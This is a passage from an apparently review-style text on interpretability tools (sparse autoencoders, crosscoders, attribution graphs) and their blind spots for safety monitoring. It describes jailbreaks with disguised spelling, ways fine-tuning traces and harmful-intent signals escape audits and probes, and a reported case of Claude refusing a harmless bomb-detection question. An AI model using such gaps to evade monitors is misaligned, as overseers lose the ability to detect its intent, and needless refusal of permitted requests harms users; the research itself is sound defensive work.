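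The trace extends beyond the first five tokens, and Minder and colleagues followed it to position 128 in the models with false beliefs. Later positions generally held less information, and agents that saw only a single later position had more variable results. Dropping only the first token would therefore leave most of the trace in the data, but starting at position 200, as Engels and colleagues do, would exclude the part where it is clearest.

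Many models always receive the same start token. Its activation can't depend on the text that follows, but it can change when training changes the model's weights. Researchers can therefore use this activation to study what training did to the model, even though it is useless for studying text.

Minder and colleagues themselves masked the first three tokens when they calculated the typical length of an activation vector, which they needed to decide how strongly to steer. Leaving these tokens out of the average was reasonable because their activation vectors are often unnaturally long. They had equally good reason to include the tokens when looking for the trace.

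### Whether the trace is an artifact of narrow training

To find out whether the models use the shift, Minder and colleagues ran both versions of a model side by side and replaced the fine-tuned activation with the original one along the direction of δ only:

h′ = h(after) + P(h(before) − h(after))

P keeps the component along δ and removes everything else. On the fine-tuning data, this raised the loss in all three models they tested, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Control directions had much smaller effects. On unrelated text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models. (It rose slightly in the Gemma model, but no more than for control directions.)

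If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even when nothing in the text suggests baking. This shift helps on the fine-tuning data but tends to hurt elsewhere, as overfitting does.

If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the 40,000 documents that taught each false belief. As few as 4,000 web texts made the trace much weaker, especially in the Llama model, where it almost disappeared. With 40,000, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2, and with 80,000, steered answers were hardly more similar to the fine-tuning data than normal answers were. A few relevant words still appeared for the Qwen model. The added text also made the models learn the false claims less well.

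Researchers often test interpretability methods on narrowly fine-tuned models because they know what the training added. Minder and colleagues worry that these models are too easy a test. They found little or no trace of broad chat training, and only a weaker one in models adapted to a particular field. In another test, they compared the fine-tuned chat model with a version from before any chat training, so the difference included the effects of both kinds of training. The agents still identified the false beliefs about as well as before, so the narrow training evidently outweighed the much broader chat training in these activations.

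The worry is justified, but the trace is part of the network. It is not a tool artifact as the first section defines the term, because removing it changes the model's predictions. The training that produced it was unusual, so a method that finds the hidden subject in such a model may fail on one whose goals came from varied training.

Some audits are meant to find the unusual training itself. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data could look for the trace to learn what a customer trained it on. Finding no trace is weak evidence that the training was harmless, since mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text was enough to make these agents fail.

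### Harmfulness and refusal at template tokens

In a chat, the template adds tokens after the user's message that end the user's turn and introduce the assistant's reply. Masking these tokens may discard information the model uses in its answer, because each token can attend to everything before it and the model has to begin its answer right after them. They are candidates for a mask because they are the same whatever the user asks.

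Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two positions only a few tokens apart: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template. At each position, they located the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, then compared the model's mistakes with these two groups. Harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the refused harmful ones at the last instruction token, but closer to the accepted harmless ones at the last template token. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

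Zhao and colleagues also tested this by steering. They took one direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions and another that separates refusal from acceptance. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This is better evidence than the grouping alone because it shows the two directions have different effects on the model's judgment.

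The two signals also respond differently to training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the representation of harmfulness hardly changed. Masking the template would keep the harmfulness signal in the data but remove the position where refusal is clearest. A researcher could then see that the model had recognized a harmful request, but might not see that it was about to comply.

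Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, studied what a model represents after it has begun to answer. In harmful and harmless conversations, they inserted the template tokens that introduce an assistant reply into the answer, at every 25 tokens up to 500. At each point, they trained one probe on the inserted tokens and another on the last token of the answer itself. Probes on the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families, and consistently did better than probes on the answer's own tokens.

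The best position was often the word "assistant" in the inserted text. A marker that ends a turn also worked much better than a line break, so adding just any token is not enough. Zhang and colleagues explain that refusals in the training data nearly always come right after these tokens, so the model learns to assess the conversation there.

Some of the accuracy may come from differences in style between the harmful and harmless conversations. But both probes used the same conversations, so style alone doesn't easily explain the gap between them. The experiment also doesn't show that template tokens hold the information during a normal answer, because a normal answer contains none. Inserting them gives the model a chance to compute the assessment, or at least to put it in a form that a simple probe can read.

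Zhang and colleagues used probes to read harmfulness at template tokens, although Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal there. A probe for harmfulness can succeed by detecting a coming refusal, because models refuse most harmful requests. But the probes also worked on a DeepSeek model that was less inclined to refuse when the tokens were inserted, so they probably detect more than a coming refusal.

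The later paper *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and it introduces a training method that links them at positions in both the prompt and the response. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful intent also did well at the token that ends the user's turn.

### Choosing a mask and reporting it

Whether an exclusion is harmless depends on the question.

| Left out | Usually harmless for | What it can hide |
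| --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | almost any question | nothing known |
| First token | what a text means, average reconstruction error | the attention sink, effects of fine-tuning |
| Tokens with extreme norms | what a text means, average reconstruction error | the same, and any other token above the cutoff |
| First 200 tokens | how SAEs handle long texts | the clearest traces of fine-tuning, short prompts |
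| Chat template | comparisons of what users write | refusal, readable judgments of harmfulness |

Excluding the first 200 tokens would be especially risky for a safety monitor, because the monitor would miss short requests entirely. For ordinary documents, the exclusion is reasonable if the researcher only wants to compare tokens with plenty of context.

A paper should list the excluded tokens exactly, because "special tokens" can mean several things. In Llama 3.1's template, the header before a reply contains special markers, the ordinary word "assistant" and two line breaks. A filter that removes only special tokens would keep the word "assistant", which a filter for the whole template would remove. McDougall and colleagues list padding and the start and end of a sequence as masked, but not the markers around chat turns.

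If the filter depends on norm or position, readers also need the cutoff and the share of tokens it removes. Delisle and Tan didn't have the cutoff for Qwen Scope, so they had to guess it before they could evaluate the SAEs fairly. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* is a good example of precise reporting. It also skips documents of fewer than 16 characters, and reports that this removed 83 of 144,467 documents (335 tokens in total) from the training data and held-out sample.

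A paper should report separately whether the mask applied to training, evaluation and the counts of how often latents fire, because only a mask in training can leave the SAE without latents for those positions. The surrounding text also matters. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat SAEs on the tokens that introduce a reply, but these tokens followed ordinary documents rather than requests, so the training data probably included few cases in which the model was about to refuse. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used real user prompts and Gemma's own replies, which should include more such cases.

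It would be most useful to report the results at the excluded positions next to the main ones. One extra line with the reconstruction error at the start token and at each template token would keep these tokens from distorting the average, and would let people who build monitors see whether they can use the SAE at those positions.

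## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

An SAE never reconstructs the original activation exactly, and researchers often call the part its latents leave unexplained "dark matter". Much of this reconstruction error can be predicted from the activation, and removing it makes the model's predictions worse, so it is not simply noise. It probably also contains some of the information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In two published cases, researchers at Anthropic tried to find out why Claude 3.5 Haiku had refused a request, and traced the refusal largely to the error of a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE.

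### How a score of 99% can hide a lost signal

For an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, the reconstruction error is

e = x − x̂

Researchers usually summarize the errors on many tokens as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Here Var adds up the variances of all coordinates. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 0.

The fraction of variance explained weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how the network uses that direction. Suppose the total variance is 100, and the activations have a value of 0.7 along one direction for harmful requests and −0.7 for harmless ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, this direction has a variance of 0.49. An SAE that always outputs zero along this direction but reconstructs everything else perfectly explains 99.5% of the variance.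 If no other direction carries the same information, a probe can perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests using the original activations but can only guess using the reconstruction.

Another common score measures how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define this "loss recovered" as

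1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

The score is (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L), where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If L is 2, L_SAE is 2.5 and L_zero is 12, the score is 95%, yet the typical probability that the model gives to the right next token has dropped from about 14% to 8%. The score is high only because zeroing the activation increases the loss so much. O'Neill and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million latents in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

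A fairly good reconstruction score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them found only 3 features. When some features were more common than others, the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. These results may not carry over to SAEs with much higher scores.

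Large SAEs for real models also have gaps. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

### Predicting the error from the activation

If the error were random noise, nobody could predict it from the activation. In the study that left out early tokens, Engels and colleagues tested whether they could predict it, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 activations and tested them on the remaining 97,000.

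They first used a probe to predict the squared length of the error. Its predictions accounted for 70 to 95% of the variance, though they were less accurate in the first and last few layers. In most layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity, the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the model's own loss were much less accurate. The probe's accuracy therefore can't be explained only by some tokens being harder than others.

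They then looked for a matrix B that predicts the whole error vector:

e ≈ Bx

This accounted for 15 to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for larger dictionaries and for higher L0.

An unlearned direction would produce this kind of predictability. If an SAE ignores a unit vector v, its error always includes (v·x)v, which is a linear function of x. A less interesting explanation is that B might only predict a fixed share of x, because reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% in Gemma Scope. The predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Engels and colleagues found about 0.5, so B captures more than this shrinkage.

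In a comparison of SAEs of different sizes, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, although less well when the sizes were far apart. Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but their largest errors are mostly on the same tokens. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE to predict which texts a large one will reconstruct badly, before spending the compute to train it.

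### The nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error, but the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the total variance. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear error. In some other layers, it shrank somewhat.

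One possible source of the nonlinear error is the threshold at which the SAE switches a latent on. Under the sparsity penalty from the first section, a latent stays off when its component has size 0.4 and comes on when it has size 2. If the latent reconstructs its component perfectly whenever it is on, the error is 0 for a component of 0, 0.4 for a component of 0.4, and 0 again for a component of 2, so it is not a linear function of the component's size. This nonlinearity would come from the SAE rather than from anything unusual in the network.

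To test whether the encoder was choosing latents badly, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and used a slower search to choose the active latents for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The encoder's poor choices are therefore not the main cause. But the search could use only as many latents as the original SAE, so it still had to leave out weak components.

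The network may also represent some things in ways that do not fit a sum of a few directions. Engels and colleagues point to earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that an SAE may need more latents to follow a curve closely, but the curve alone doesn't prove that some error must always remain. The review also notes that researchers have used "dark matter" for several quantities, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

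Engels and colleagues expected the nonlinear error to contain fewer features that an SAE could still learn than the linear error. They took an SAE whose two errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences support the hypothesis, but they are small. The linear error was also hard to reconstruct, so it is probably not just a collection of missing latents.

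### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect what the model predicts, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise. Engels and colleagues inserted reconstructions into Gemma 2 9B, then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part.

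Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors do more harm than other errors of the same size. In a 2024 experiment on GPT-2, replacing a residual-stream activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something important. But Engels and colleagues report that when two follow-up studies instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations, the gap disappeared.

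The choice of baseline matters because most random directions are unlike anything the network normally processes. Suppose the later layers respond mainly to 77 of 768 directions. On average, a random vector has about 10% of its squared length in those 77. The difference between two real activations probably has a much larger share there, as does an SAE error made up of missed features.

The results are therefore compatible. An SAE error does more harm than random noise of the same length, but about as much as a comparable difference between real activations. This is a reason not to treat the error as noise, but it doesn't show that SAEs fail in an especially damaging way.

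### Attempts to shrink the error

Other SAEs capture some of the missing information. Engels and colleagues used SAEs for the preceding layer and for the attention and MLP outputs that feed into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. From these reconstructions they could predict 6 to 10% of the error at layer 20, and 4 to 14% of its nonlinear part. This could help researchers trace causes from layer to layer, but most of the error remains unexplained.

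Training on a narrower subject helps more. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. At the same L0, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly, which fits the idea that the medical SAEs had learned directions the general ones had missed. For example, the medical SAEs had latents for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while the researchers' examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and forms of "get".

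About 94% of the medical texts came from a single collection of entrance exam questions, and all of them had the same format. The gain may be smaller on more varied medical writing. A specialized SAE also requires someone to choose its subject in advance, which makes it less suitable for finding unknown concepts.

A smaller reconstruction error is not always an improvement. *Tree SAE* (2026) compared several designs and found that MP-SAE reconstructed activations best but had the least interpretable latents. MP-SAE's interpretability score fell further as more latents fired. Such an SAE may move content from the error into latents that nobody can explain. But this trade-off is not inevitable. The paper's own design, which arranges latents in a hierarchy, reconstructed activations better than two common alternatives and was about as interpretable as the better of them.

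*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) accepts the reconstruction error. It runs the rest of the language model on the reconstruction and proposes a framework for certifying when the result is a faithful stand-in for the original model.

### Detecting harmful intent from reconstructions

The best evidence that the error can matter for safety comes from a March 2025 post by Smith and colleagues, which also introduced the penalty on dense latents. They wanted to detect users' requests for harmful help, and expected classifiers based on a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than ordinary probes would, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

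Their training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They added jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. A request still counted as harmful if the model complied. The researchers also placed harmful requests inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a text, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing dangerous vocabulary.

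The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the validation set had 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 prompts from other datasets tested the probes on unfamiliar data. These included harmless requests that sound harmful, two new jailbreaks, and new innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues trained some probes on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and others on SAE reconstructions of those activations. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

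| Result | Training data | Similar data | Unfamiliar data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss of score with the original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss of score with an SAE finetuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar data, the score fell to about 0.95 with the original SAE and 0.96 with the finetuned one. The probe on raw activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of 1,000 pairs, compared with about 49 for the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction. The loss was barely noticeable on prompts similar to the training data, so a developer who tested a monitor only on such prompts would wrongly conclude that the SAE had kept nearly everything relevant.

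Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents did worse than ordinary probes. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it still did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts.

One possible explanation is that the SAE loses part of the concept of harmful intent, because it lacks latents for some of the relevant directions or its latents capture them imprecisely. Another is that harmful intent is not a basic unit of the model. It might be a mixture of many concepts, such as danger, violence and the typical style of a jailbreak, and it may depend partly on the judgment of the people who labeled the data. Even a perfect SAE would then have no single latent for it, while a probe could still combine all the concepts involved. Smith and colleagues suspect that several causes contributed.

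The second reading explains the poor results with a few latents better than it explains the results with full reconstructions. A probe on the full reconstruction can combine everything the SAE has rebuilt, so it should still detect the mixture if the reconstruction contains all its parts. The drop on unfamiliar data therefore suggests that some of the information went into the reconstruction error. But the probe may instead have learned an accidental pattern from the training data, even though a more reliable signal was available.

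Researchers could check this by keeping the probe that they trained on raw activations. Its score for a prompt splits exactly into two parts:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

The probe's weights are w, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error is e. If w·e alone separates harmful from harmless prompts in the unfamiliar data, the error contains part of the signal.

A shortage of conversations in the SAE's training data can explain only some of the loss. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs trained on web text had no latents for refusal but SAEs trained on chats did. Smith and colleagues also found that finetuning on chats helped, but it removed only about a fifth of the loss on unfamiliar data. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

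Results from other groups are mixed. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes also beat SAEs at detecting deception. Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, using the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the prompt.

SAEs also contributed indirectly to the DeepMind probes. One of the latents that best separated the two original datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers then removed such differences in format, which probably helped the ordinary probes generalize.

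### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which trace how latents led to a model's output on one prompt, include the reconstruction error explicitly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident.

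To study a single prompt, researchers add the transcoder's exact error at each layer and token to this replacement model, and they hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however large the transcoder's errors were.

With these factors fixed, the input to a latent t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s:

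hₜ = Σ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier node and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. The earlier node can be a latent, an input token or an error node. An error node affects later latents but has no inputs of its own, so a researcher can't trace its causes. If a latent receives 3 from another latent, 1 from a token and 2 from an error node, a third of its input is unexplained.

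These gaps compound along a chain of causes. If 80% of every node's input comes from latents or tokens, a researcher can explain 64% over two steps and only 51% over three. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores. The completeness score measures the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37, so graphs with similar gaps at each step can differ widely in how much of the influence they trace to the prompt.

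Error nodes are older than this method. Marks and colleagues used them in 2024 for circuits built from SAE latents. O'Neill and colleagues consider this a partial improvement on methods that leave the error out, but they note that much of the error still seems to consist of structure the SAE has not learned. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* also includes error nodes in its graphs.

### Pruning and fixed attention

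Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues first convert the connections into each node to positive shares that add up to one, and put these shares in a matrix A. They then calculate

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A contains the direct influences between nodes, A² contains the influences over two steps, and so on. Their sum, B, gives the total influence of each node on every other. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, enough to account for about 80% of the total. Among the connections that remain, it keeps those responsible for about 98% of the influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and leaves about one in 500 connections.

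Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them to make the graphs readable. They report results at four node thresholds for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score here counts removed nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
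| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default graph is readable, but it leaves 30% of the important inputs unexplained. Pruning can also hide a cause that is spread over many weak nodes. A researcher who suspects this can raise the threshold to keep more nodes.

Holding attention fixed omits information that a higher threshold can't recover. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to latents that respond to text following that letter. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected where the model attended. Further experiments found latents that seemed to mark the correct answer and played a crucial role.

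For the same reason, a graph doesn't explain why an attention head puts its weight on the first token and switches off. Holding normalization fixed also hides other effects. The entropy direction that Sun and colleagues found among the dense latents works mostly through normalization, so such a graph would miss most of its influence even if the transcoder represented it perfectly.

The graphs also normally show only active latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, which other latents suppress when the model recognizes a name. If the model then invents an answer, it does so partly because these latents were inactive, but the graph omits them unless the researcher adds them.

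### Refusals that led into the error

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a program that steals passwords, with some of the words scrambled and irregularly capitalized, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal latents. This didn't surprise them, because the transcoder was likely to reconstruct such unusual text poorly. This is a weakness for a safety monitor, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often choose unusual wording on purpose.

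*Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak* (Chen and Lindsey, 2025) examined another refusal in more detail. The prompt spelled the word "bomb" as separate letters and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put them together and explain how to make one. Claude refused. In the graph, latents for bombs and weapons activated latents for harmful requests, which at first seemed to explain the refusal.

But the graph contained no latents specifically about making a bomb, although such latents had driven the refusal of a direct request. A general "bomb" latent did promote several of the latents for harmful requests. It could not be the whole explanation, because it fired even more strongly on a harmless question about detecting a bomb, which Claude answered. When Chen and Lindsey set this latent aside and traced the earliest latents for harmful requests further back, they found mostly error nodes.

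The researchers could still test what the graph implied. The word "make" had little importance in it, so replacing "make" with "detect" should hardly change the response. Claude refused the harmless version too, and wrongly replied that it did not give advice about creating explosives. It also refused when the researchers just asked how to detect a bomb and spelled "bomb" in separate letters. The spelling therefore seemed to make refusal more likely.

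A second graph showed why Claude wrote the mistaken word "creating". Once Claude had begun to refuse, the sentence had to name something harmful, and Claude combined this requirement with the topic of bombs. When Chen and Lindsey strongly suppressed the latents for refusal, Claude continued the sentence with "bomb detection" instead, which described the request correctly.

Chen and Lindsey suspect that Claude learned to refuse requests with disguised spelling because its training included similar jailbreaks, but they found no latent for disguised text to support this. Such a feature may lie in the part of the model's computation that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, or the refusal may have had another cause.

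*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published graphs merge the error nodes from all layers into one node per token, which makes it harder to see where in the network an explanation fails. They warn that the method could easily miss computation relevant to safety. If an audit using these graphs found nothing wrong, they would consider that only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

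## Patterns produced by the tool itself

Some patterns that look meaningful come from the tool, and researchers are right to discard them. When one group compared a language model with its chat version, two thirds of the concepts that seemed exclusive to the chat model were also in the original. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also produce latents with accurate descriptions even when the network is untrained. When researchers retrain an SAE with a large dictionary, most of its latents may not reappear, although that alone doesn't make them artifacts.

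### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing from data, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. In one type of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomized the rest. A third was the model before its first training step.

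They also tested a case in which the interpretability score should fail. They gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the word "small" never had the same vector twice.

Each SAE was scored on 100 latents by asking a language model to judge, from each latent's description, whether the latent fires on tokens marked in a text. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the scores with inconsistent token vectors were close to chance. In the smallest model, however, the randomized versions scored lower than the original. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

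The number of different tokens that a latent responds to did distinguish trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated a latent most and calculated

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer. In the randomized copies it was usually lower and did not rise. One latent from an untrained network fired on "trainers" whether the word meant training equipment or shoes. A latent in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

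Heap and colleagues also consider a defense of the SAEs, which is that random networks pass on structure from their input. Suppose a token vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active, only in different directions, so an SAE can find them. In toy experiments, random networks even seemed to make data easier to describe with few latents, including data that had no such structure. Heap and colleagues do not determine which of these effects explains their results.

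On this account, the "trainers" latent reflects a word that was in the text and therefore in the activations. Its good score doesn't show that the network had learned something. Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, and claim only that a high average score can't show that they do. The problem may be worse for text than for other data. They cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A single word often carries a concept, but a single input to a chess model need not correspond to a useful idea such as a fork.

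*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses this control by keeping the trained network and randomizing part of the SAE. One version fixed the decoder at its random starting values and another fixed the encoder. A third trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. The restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding known concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

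These SAEs are less random than they sound. Even with a fixed decoder, the encoder can learn which texts make a latent fire, which is what the interpretability score measures. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with the useful direction. So the experiment is good evidence that high scores are too easy to get, but weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs learn little.

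### How a crosscoder compares two models

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further. A crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a relative of the SAE that can show what this training changed. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single list of latent values f. It then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate set of directions:

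h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

h(chat) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

Each latent j therefore has two directions. If both are long, both models seem to use the concept. If the base direction has almost zero length, the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. Researchers had interpreted such latents as concepts that chat training introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these latents are artifacts of the training penalty. (Minder and Dumas also led the study of fine-tuning traces in the first few tokens.) The original crosscoder adds the following penalty for each latent, multiplied by a constant:

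fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

This can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways. The first is what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the latent's value is 1, and each unit of direction length adds a penalty of 0.5. For the base model, a direction of length 0.2 would remove a squared error of 0.04 but add a penalty of 0.1, so training shrinks it to zero. For the chat model, a direction of length 0.75 lowers the sum of squared error and penalty from 1 to about 0.44, so training keeps it. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the concept is left in the reconstruction error.

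In the second mechanism, latent decoupling, the base model's reconstruction still includes the concept but represents it with other latents. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, with a latent value of 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared latent has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A pair of latents, one for each model, has a penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may learn the pair, and the concept then appears as two differences between the models when there are none.

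The pair can even use fewer latents than an accurate description would. If the two models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of texts, an accurate description needs three latents, one for the texts they share and one for each model's remaining texts. The pair achieves the same loss with two, which leaves room in the dictionary for something else.

### A test for exclusive latents

Minder and colleagues exposed these artifacts by looking for the supposedly exclusive latents in the base model's activations. For each latent, they found the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits those activations:

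minimize Σ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(base)(x)‖²

The sum runs over many texts x. The same calculation for the chat model gives a second β, and the ratio is the first β divided by the second. This ratio is near 0 for a latent truly exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. For example, if the concept is equally strong in both models when present, but the base model contains it on only 80% of the texts where the latent fires, the ratio is 0.8.

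Applying the test to parts of the base activation shows which mechanism is responsible, because the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction error after complete shrinkage and in its reconstruction after latent decoupling.

The next version of the training used a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on the length of the directions, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. It keeps only the largest latent values in each batch of texts, so that a fixed number of latents fire per token on average. A shared latent uses one of these places and a pair uses two, so training favors the shared one.

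The table shows how many latents seemed exclusive to the further-trained model and how many of those were false, meaning their ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Original penalty: seemed exclusive | False | BatchTopK: seemed exclusive | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
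| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In the first comparison, 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 in the original crosscoder, so it did not avoid errors just by reporting fewer differences. The zeros in the last two rows are less informative, because a method that reports no exclusive latents can't report false ones. In the medical comparison, the test found 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2 that the usual cutoff on direction length missed.

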